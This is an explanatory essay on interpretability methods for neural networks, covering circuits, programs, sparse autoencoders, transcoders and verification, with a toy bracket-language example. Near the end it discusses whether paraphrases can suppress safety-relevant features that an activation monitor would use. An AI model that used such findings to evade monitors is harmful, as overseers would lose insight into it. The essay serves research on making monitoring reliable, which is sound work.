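# Circuits, programs, automata and causal abstractions: choosing the level of description for what a neural network computes

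## One network, five descriptions, and two uses for them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training changes these settings little by little until the function gives good outputs. This produces a long list of numbers but no explanation of the method they carry out. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain that method by replacing the network's arithmetic with a simpler description. The description can be a circuit (a selection of the network's parts), a short program, a finite-state machine, a causal model with a few variables, or a sentence in plain words. Each description has a domain, the set of inputs for which its author claims it holds.

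The best kind of description depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know why a network gave one odd answer has a different need from a regulator who wants to know that it will never give a certain answer.

### Inside a transformer

Most networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and produces an output at every position. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on a particular input, so they change from one input to another.

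Every position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. The stream starts as the sum of two vectors that the network looks up, one for the symbol and one for its place in the sequence. Each later component reads the stream and adds its result to it.

*Attention heads* carry information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of vectors from those positions to the stream. If the scores are all equal, the head averages the vectors up to and including the current position. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. This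 lets it compute thresholds, for example. In symbols, one layer turns the vector x at a position into x + A + M(x + A), where A is the sum of the heads' outputs and M is the MLP. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each component, a step called layer normalization.

After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into *output scores*, or logits, one for each symbol. A language model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

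### A network that reads brackets

Here, a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) defines the depth of a string at any point as the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. The language D4 contains the well-nested strings whose depth never goes above four, so aaaabbbb belongs to it and aaaaabbbbb does not. It can be written as the pattern `(a(a(a(ab)*b)*b)*b)*`, where the star means "any number of times, including none". *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) notes that nesting in natural languages also tends to stay below a small constant.

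After each symbol, the network must predict which symbols may come next. It has three outputs, which are scores for a, b and the end of the string. A sigmoid maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and a symbol counts as allowed if this value exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the score is positive. The correct answers depend only on the depth d: a is allowed when d is below four, b when d is above zero, and the end when d is zero.

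This task can be surprisingly hard for small transformers. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained them on D4 and counted a test string as correct only if the network got every step right. The score was 90.2 percent at the lengths seen in training and 3.3 percent on longer strings. They also showed that a transformer without position vectors cannot do the task at all. When every symbol is an a, its attention averages identical vectors, so the result is the same after the fourth a as after the first.

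Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small networks built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on strings of up to about 50 symbols and looked for ones that still worked at lengths up to 150. Their D4 network did, and they recovered a short method from it. Every input begins with a start marker. The network averages over everything so far with equal weights, which yields the shares of a, of b and of the marker. After n brackets the marker's share is 1/(n + 1), which the network uses as a unit. Four brackets are open exactly when the share of a exceeds the share of b by four times the share of the marker. After aaaa the three shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so the difference is exactly four times the marker's share and another a is not allowed. After aaaab they are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.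 The difference is now 3/6, less than the 4/6 required, so a is allowed again.

The same network looks quite different in each of the five kinds of description.

Described as a circuit, the network might consist of one attention head that spreads its attention evenly, the MLP that processes the head's output, and the connections linking them to the input and the output scores. Replacing the activations of all the other parts with fixed values should leave the network's answers unchanged.

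Huang and colleagues describe the network as a four-line program. The first line averages the symbols, the second applies a threshold function to the averages, the third passes the result on as scores, and the fourth applies the sigmoid.

The finite-state machine description has one state for each depth from zero to four. Reading an *a* moves the machine up one state, and reading a *b* moves it down one. The top state has no legal move for *a*. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives the smallest such machines for depths one and two.

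In the causal model, the string determines a variable d, and d determines which symbols are allowed next. Under this description, some group of activations plays the role of d. An experimenter can test this by running the network on ab, which may be followed by a or the end, while overwriting those activations with their values from a run on aaaa. If the description is correct, the network should then allow only b.

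The network calculates how many brackets are open using the proportions of the symbols, and allows another "a" only if fewer than four are open.

A toy safety property for this example is that *the network never allows a fifth opening bracket while four are open*. More precisely, for every beginning of a D4 string at which d = 4, the score for a is not positive. A violation would be harmless, but the property has the same form as requirements that people would like to place on larger systems. One counterexample is enough to refute it, provided that the string is the beginning of a D4 string. No D4 string begins with b, so the network's behavior on strings that do is irrelevant.

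### Marr's three levels

The usual way to sort such explanations comes from the study of vision. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is appropriate because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods makes no difference to the total. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wiring. Marr described the levels as coupled "only loosely", since a choice at one level still leaves a wide choice at the others.

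For the bracket network, the top level is the rule that links depth to allowed symbols, and the middle level is the method of shares and thresholds. The bottom level is harder to identify, because it could be the heads and weights or the chips that run them. If it is the chips, the weights are more like software. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four levels instead of three, with a separate level for choosing the particular mechanisms that carry out an algorithm before anyone builds them in hardware.

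Interpretability researchers have readily adopted the scheme. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask authors to state the level of their main claim, and they use grammar as an example. A top-level claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A middle-level claim is that it finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and picks a verb to match. A bottom-level claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts research on explaining AI by the three levels, though only "roughly".

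They disagree, however, about where circuits belong. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits at the bottom level, implementation, and give induction heads as their example. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and retrieves what came after it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also associates the study of circuits with implementation. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add a fourth level for primitive operations, between algorithm and implementation, and place the work on induction heads there. Their extra level falls in much the same place as the one in Marr's working paper, which suggests that the line between algorithm and implementation is hard to draw.

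Most of the five descriptions can apply at more than one level, and the finite-state machine is the clearest example. At the top level, it describes exactly which strings are legal. At the next level, it describes a method in which the machine's state moves up or down by one step with each symbol. That is false of the bracket network, which averages the whole string again from the beginning at each position. Anyone who presents the machine therefore has to make clear whether they are describing the legal strings or the network's method.

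Programs belong mainly to the middle level, but Huang and colleagues wrote theirs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, so their programs also convey something about the material. A circuit starts at the bottom level and moves up once its author says what each part does. Vilas and colleagues count causal models among the ways to write down an algorithm, and treat causal abstraction, the method of checking such a model against a network, as a way to connect levels. Geiger (2025) restates circuit analysis as a case of causal abstraction, so the five kinds of description are not sharply separate either. Sentences can describe any level, and the grammar examples above include one for each.

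### Describing a part, or describing the whole coarsely

Marr's levels also don't specify how much of the network a description covers or how detailed it is. Vilas and colleagues make the point about detail when they call levels of abstraction "orthogonal" to levels of explanation. For example, we can describe the implementation level neuron by neuron or in large modules.

In a 2022 post, *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, Erik Jenner borrowed two useful terms from mathematics, where they name the results of two standard ways to make a set smaller. A subset keeps only some of the set's members, while a quotient is made by sorting all the members into groups and treating each group as a single thing. A detailed account of a few of a network's parts is like a subset, and an account of the entire network as a handful of interacting modules, with their insides left unexplained, is like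 a quotient.

Subset and quotient descriptions also apply to behavior. Let f be the function that the network computes, from inputs X to outputs Y. A subset description gives f exactly, but only on a smaller set of inputs X′. A quotient description covers all of X, but gives only the group into which each output falls. For the bracket network, a subset description could give the exact outputs on strings of up to eight symbols. The network's three yes-or-no outputs allow eight possible answers, and a quotient description could sort these into two groups, those that permit *a* and those that do not.

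Jenner suspected that the two senses go together, in that people who explain a few parts usually do so for a few inputs, but offered this as an intuition that probably has exceptions. The distinction applies only to accounts of a network's internals, so a simpler function fitted to the outputs alone is neither kind. At the time, Jenner thought most interpretability research was of the subset kind and wanted to see more of the other. The two kinds converge as the part grows to include nearly everything or the groups become very fine, and the four-line bracket program comes close to that limit. In a later *Research agenda*, Jenner described abstractions as partial descriptions of an algorithm that discard irrelevant details, and judged them by how useful they are for a specific purpose.

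The toy safety property requires little information about the output, only whether a is allowed. Inconveniently, it requires this for every input string at which four brackets are open, without exception.

### Accounting for a behavior, and ruling one out

Suppose the network refuses an a after aaaa and somebody asks why. A good answer identifies what produced the refusal on that string and, ideally, on similar ones. It can be local, and slightly wrong elsewhere, without losing much of its value. Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it matched the network at every position on at least 90 percent of sampled strings, which seems a reasonable standard for this purpose. That standard is inadequate for the safety property, because the violations might be among the remaining strings.

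Testing the property exhaustively instead is feasible only for short strings, if at all. At length 50 there are about 141 billion beginnings of D4 strings with four brackets open, which is perhaps within reach for a tiny network, but at length 150 there are about 10^35. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue more generally in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that exhaustive testing is often infeasible, so safety also requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which explanations of single outputs do not provide even when combined. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, but it became easy to explain and predict after researchers discovered neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing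 and to its written name.

The example shows that understanding one part of a network can reveal that a failure is possible. Showing that a failure is impossible takes more, because another part might produce it by a different route. One proposal is to list all of a network's features (the directions or units in its activations that each respond to one recognizable thing) and check whether each is safe. This check would be useful only if the list were complete. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the proposal to two earlier publications and argues that the strong hypotheses about features it implies are probably untrue.

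Even when a description of the method is correct and accounts for every part, it may not tell us whether the network carries the method out correctly. In the bracket network, the quantity that decides about a is the share of a, minus the share of b, minus four times the share of the marker, which equals (d − 4)/(n + 1). It is zero when four brackets are open and −1/(n + 1) when three are, so after 150 brackets the two cases differ by only 1/151, and the MLP has to tell them apart every time. Whether it does depends on the actual weights and on how the computer rounds. Bhattamishra and colleagues identify this sort of ratio as the point where limited precision becomes the bottleneck. The finite-state machine and the sentence in words contain none of this information.

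Ruling out a behavior can require much less insight than explaining one. For example, the statement that the score for `a` is never positive when four brackets are open doesn't explain the network's behavior, because it leaves out what the heads do, how the network treats `b`, and why it rejects anything. But proving that statement from the weights for every string in the domain would be enough to establish the safety property.

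## Circuits: the part of a network that produces a behavior

Circuits are the kind of description closest to the network because they consist of the network's own parts. To define a circuit, we represent the network as a *computation graph* G. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges carry one component's output to a later component's input. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component an edge to every later one. A circuit C is a subgraph of G that someone claims is responsible for a behavior.

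Testing the claim requires a decision about the rest of the network. An experimenter cannot simply cut it out, since the parts inside C take its outputs as input. The usual solution is *patching*, also called ablation: run the whole network, but overwrite the activations outside C with substitute values, α. Write f_G(x) for the network's normal output on x, and f_C(x | α) for its output after the overwriting. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a strict condition for faithfulness:

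‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the domain,

where the bars measure the distance between the two outputs and δ is a tolerance. Most published circuits have passed a weaker test. Their authors compared averages over a sample of prompts, and in an average a result that is too high on one prompt can cancel one that is too low on another.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small predicts the next word in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, by 3.56 points on average.

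Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. For each sentence, they built a contrast sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. They ran the model on the original sentence while replacing one head's output along a chosen route with that head's output from the contrast sentence. The route mattered if this replacement reduced the model's preference for Mary.

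Wang and colleagues began with the direct routes from each head to the output scores. Three late heads had a large positive effect. These heads attended mainly to Mary and copied whatever name they attended to, so the team called them name movers. Two other heads lowered the score of the right name.

Next they looked for what steered the name movers toward Mary. Four heads in earlier layers did this by reducing the name movers' attention to John. Those four depended on still earlier heads, active at the second "John", which signaled that the name had already occurred and where. The full circuit of 26 heads finds the names, discards any that is repeated, and outputs the one that remains. Every MLP layer was left running throughout, so the circuit explains only the attention part of the computation.

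Patching everything outside the circuit reduced the average score difference by 0.46, leaving 87 percent of the original. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead. A circuit without these backup heads could match the model's output and still be missing part of how the model produces it. They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same set of heads is removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets and whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the set that would make the two differ most, which produced a gap of 3.09 points.

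The circuit did expose a weakness in the model. The method relies on spotting the repeated name, so a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 percent. But the three-step method, taken literally, leaves no name to output when both are repeated. GPT-2 still ranked Mary above John more than three times out of four, so it must do more than those three steps on sentences outside the original templates.

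### Letting an algorithm prune the graph

Tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and moves backward from the output. It patches one edge at a time with a value from a contrast prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold. The threshold determines the size of the circuit.

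Testing every edge separately is slow in a large model. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects together, by multiplying the change in an edge's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output responds to that activation. The estimate is poor when the response is far from a straight line. A refinement, EAP-IG, moves the input from the contrast prompt to the original in K small steps and averages the gradients g along the way:

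score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_(K−1)) / K,

where a_k is the edge's activation after k steps. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats EAP-IG as the state of the art among methods that intervene on the network.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed the formula to weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step: score = Σ g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k). They proved that when several branches add up, this formula ranks them in the order of their true patching effects, which EAP-IG can get wrong. They also compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. Circuits found with the new scores overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

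### One circuit, many scores

The 87 percent figure depends on how the circuit was tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Wang and colleagues had patched whole nodes, at specified word positions, with mean values. Patching edges instead raised the score substantially, and with the positions specified the median went well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when the patched values came from one other prompt instead of a mean, or when every position was patched instead of specified ones. Sentences that introduce John before Mary scored higher than those with Mary first, and the result also depended on whether averaging came before or after taking percentages.

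Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Patching with zeros removes everything a component writes, whereas patching with means or resampled values preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carried only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge belonged in the circuit when they patched with zeros, which destroyed that information, but not when they patched with resampled values, which left it intact.

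The start marker in the bracket network raises the same problem. If the network follows the recovered method exactly, it allows another *a* when (d − 4)/(n + 1) is negative, and the −4 comes from the marker. Setting the marker's contribution to zero leaves d/(n + 1), which is never negative, so the network would never allow an *a*. Replacing the contribution with its value from another string of the same length changes nothing. Whether the marker counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on which patch is used.

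To test how fragile the usual patch values are, Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small image classifiers by patching with zeros or means, then let the patch values vary over everything the network could produce within a region of inputs. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs, only 46.4 percent of the zero-patched circuits and 33.3 percent of the mean-patched ones stayed within the tolerance. In one trained on runway images, the figures were 57.1 and 63.3 percent, so neither choice is reliably safer.

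The discovered circuit is just as sensitive to the choice of method as the score is. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, on a number-comparison task, changing how EAP-IG did its patching and how it combined scores across prompts produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the typical circuit. On IOI, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071.

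The circuit also depends on how the prompt is worded, and here the cause seems to lie in the models. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges, though circuits within a group shared many. The same dependence on templates appeared on IOI and in a second model, and training with few nonzero weights did not clearly remove it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found this dependence, using a different algorithm. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. The stated domain of a circuit should at least list its templates.

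Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues traced such extreme scores largely to division by a number close to zero. The full model shows hardly any preference on those prompts, so a modest difference between the circuit and the model becomes a huge percentage.

### The errors a circuit leaves out

GPT-2 small gets slightly under 1 percent of IOI prompts wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes. They used the manual circuit and three automated ones, including one from Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. With mean patching, the circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers but a much smaller share of its errors. In the results below, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same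 average score difference as the model.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean patching | Faithfulness, resampled | Errors matched, mean patching | Errors matched, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

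There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The automated methods' objective was to match the model's full output probabilities, including its errors, so a preference for correct answers cannot explain the result.

Errors tend to occur where the *margin*, the gap between the top two scores, is small and a slight disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers of similar margin. This reduced the difference between the two groups on several multiple-choice tests in larger models, but on IOI a difference remained in every configuration.

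This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a circuit as evidence of safety. If the bracket network allowed a fifth opening bracket on some rare string, it would be making this kind of error, and a circuit with an excellent average score might well give the correct answer on that string even though the network does not.

### How small can a circuit be?

The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit for itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small circuit sufficient for a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem Σ₂-complete, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit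 then involves a search through the inputs. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size does not generally make the problem less hard. These are worst-case results, and finding circuits in trained networks may be easier.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
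- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0

The operation ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so anything combined with itself gives 0. The output combines all six nodes with ⊕. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output equals x2. A circuit here is any subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if it gives x2 on all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

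| Notion | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example | Subsets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v1 | 1 |

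Testing nodes one at a time can miss superfluous nodes. In the set v1, v2, v3, removing v2 alone leaves x1 ⊕ x2, which is wrong, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves the correct answer. The pair v2, v4 contains no superfluous nodes, but it computes x2 as x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), which is a different route from v1's. The full network contains both routes, and faithfulness is no reason to prefer either.

Greedy pruning, the basic idea behind ACDC, stops at five nodes on this example when one would be enough. Starting with all six nodes, it can remove v6 and then nothing else, whatever order it follows. This happens because adding a node can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as when v2 is added to v1. If adding nodes never broke faithfulness, a single greedy pass would always end in a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding nodes never breaks faithfulness under certain stricter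 tests, which cover whole ranges of inputs and patch values.

Circuits that satisfy the weaker notions take much less computation to find. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of faithfulness tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The method fixes an order for removing components, then uses binary search to find a point where removing one more makes the circuit unfaithful. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size.

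The criteria used for IOI have similar oddities. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed circuits that were faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions, even though smaller circuits also met all three.

### What a circuit says about the brackets

Suppose again that the bracket network follows the recovered method exactly. Its graph for strings of eight symbols has a separate node for each component at each position. Attention at the last position averages over the marker and all eight symbols. If a string has four open brackets, patching in a *b* in place of an *a* lowers the apparent depth to two, and the network wrongly allows another *a*. The circuit therefore needs an edge from every position where the symbol can vary, which is every symbol position except the first, because every D4 string begins with *a*. If the patches are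 zeros, the circuit also needs edges from the first symbol and the marker.

The result is a list of edges leading to a head, an MLP and the output. It doesn't specify the counting rule, since a network with a limit of three brackets, or one that checks whether most symbols are *a*, could have the same edges. The circuit also doesn't extend to strings of ten symbols, because their graph has more nodes. At an odd length such as nine, the depth is always one or three, so the correct answers never vary, and a circuit with no edges gets them right if its patches come from other strings of that length. Treating the head as one node across all positions gives a single circuit that covers every length, but that circuit gives even less information about the method.

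A circuit does show where in the network a decision takes place, which somebody needs to know to repair the network or attach a monitor to its activations. If the bracket network let a fifth *a* through after 150 symbols because its MLP could not separate two nearly equal values, the rule in words would not show which weights to adjust.

In a study of IOI errors, Zhang and colleagues restored omitted heads at selected positions until the manual circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's errors on fresh sentences, up from 14.2 percent. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This let them trace 137 newly reproduced errors. Many depended on the object that changed hands in the sentence. Replacing the information drawn from that word with information from "snack" restored the right name in 107 cases. The object, which the three-step method leaves out, had altered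 the signals that normally steer attention away from the repeated name.

A location found on one set of prompts may be the wrong place to intervene on another. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one sentence into a second to encourage plural verbs, and the model favored singular ones instead. Earlier interventions on circuits had improved benchmark results, so the approach can work, but anyone using it for repair or monitoring has to retest it on new wordings.

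## What the parts of a circuit should be: neurons, learned features or replacement networks

The circuits in the last section consist of large parts (attention heads and whole MLP layers). One MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and an edge into the layer does not show which of them matter.

A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. The layer's first matrix and nonlinear function give it a single number, its activation, and it adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. If a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its vector, the layer computes

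M(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m,

apart from a constant. The equation is exact, so a circuit made of neurons is still a circuit of the original network. The long-standing doubt about neurons is whether any one of them means anything.

### Superposition

Early work on an image model found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

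The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons: 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this example represents no more concepts than neurons, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. The drawback is that neuron 1 fires for two unrelated concepts, cats and chairs. The scheme also depends on concepts rarely occurring together, because a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons and so falsely indicate bread as well.

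If networks represent concepts as combinations of neurons, individual neurons are the wrong parts for a circuit, and researchers have to recover the concepts from the combinations.

### Learning the features with a second network

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that researchers train to do this. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the original network, converts it into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

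f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec f + b_dec ≈ h

The matrices W and vectors b are learned, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the difference between h and its reconstruction, usually with a penalty for active features. Some versions keep only the K largest features instead of using a penalty. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, so each column is a candidate direction for one concept.

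In the three-neuron example, where 1 means a neuron fires and 0 means it doesn't, a cat feature could be ReLU(n1 + n2 − n3 − 1). This equals 1 for cat (1, 1, 0) and 0 for chair (1, 0, 1) and bread (0, 1, 1). Real autoencoders are far larger. One for GPT-2 turns the 768 numbers at each position into 24,576 features. A language model then labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

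A *transcoder* has the same form but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce the layer's output:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

The autoencoder only represents a vector in a different form, while the transcoder replaces a computation. Both are replacement networks that are trained separately from the original and only approximate the part they replace.

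### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit with features as its nodes. To draw one, researchers usually replace the MLP layers with transcoders, run the modified model on a single prompt, and hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. Feature i adds its activation f_i times its decoder column d_i to the stream, and a later feature j multiplies the stream by its own encoder row e_j. The direct effect of i on j at the same position is therefore

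f_i × (e_j · d_i).

An effect that passes through an attention head is also multiplied by that head's matrices and attention weight. The largest effects become the edges of the graph.

These edges belong to the modified model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress this point in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* because readers often take the results as facts about the original model. An experimenter can make the two models agree on a prompt by adding back each transcoder's error on that prompt as a constant. But the constant is correct only for that prompt, and Ladner and Althoff object that such repairs partly defeat the purpose of finding a mechanism that works across inputs.

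The errors can be large. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A graph that spans the network needs replacements at many layers, which may reduce performance further.

### Do the features survive a paraphrase?

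Ladner and Althoff used autoencoders and transcoders for five open models to test whether the active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In each test sentence, they picked a word with many dictionary senses and changed only the text before it, since later words cannot affect the activations at that position. They replaced one word with a synonym for a minor change, replaced all the content words for a medium change, and had a language model rephrase the sentence for a major change.

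They recorded the activations at the chosen word for every variant and found the smallest box containing them, which gives each coordinate a range of values. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. The table gives the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap from the last section, at each model's worst layer.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
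|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
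| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Two sets of 20 features with an index of 0.27 share eight or nine features, and two with an index of 0.05 share about two. Neither kind of replacement is consistently more stable. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its autoencoder, but in both Gemma models the autoencoder was more stable.

The true worst case may be lower than the search found. But the box also contains many points that none of the paraphrases produce, such as one that combines the lowest value of one coordinate with the highest value of another. The paper's most striking example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. On the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features of Gemma 2's autoencoder concerned biology. All four dropped out of the top eight at a point in the box spanned by swaps such as "somebody"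 for "someone". An optimizer found that point by pushing down those four features, and the point may not match any actual paraphrase, so the example does not show that typing "somebody" would fool a monitor.

Ladner and Althoff add that the model itself may respond differently to a paraphrase, in which case its features should change. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the minor paraphrases. Low overlap can therefore result from the model's sensitivity to wording as well as from a poor replacement.

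### Putting a limit on the error

High overlap would not be enough either. An autoencoder that showed the same harmless features for every input would have perfect overlap and tell an auditor nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore define a separate condition for accuracy. A replacement is *δ-equivalent* to the original on a set H of activation vectors if, for every h in H,

max_j |h_j − SAE(h)_j| ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or

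max_j |MLP(h)_j − TC(h)_j| ≤ δ for a transcoder.

In words, no coordinate is ever off by more than δ. A sample of points cannot establish this, because H contains infinitely many.

To prove that the replacement's output stays within δ of the original part's output for every input in the box, Ladner and Althoff joined the two into a single network that outputs their difference, and passed the whole box through it. The verifier can compute exactly how a matrix transforms a set of this kind. It approximates each nonlinear function with a straight line plus an interval wide enough to cover the gap between the line and the function. The final set contains every error that can occur and perhaps some that cannot, which makes it a *sound over-approximation*. If the set lies within δ of zero in every coordinate, the proof is complete. Searching over values of δ gives the smallest bound the verifier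 can prove, and an attack that looks for large errors gives a lower bound on the true δ.

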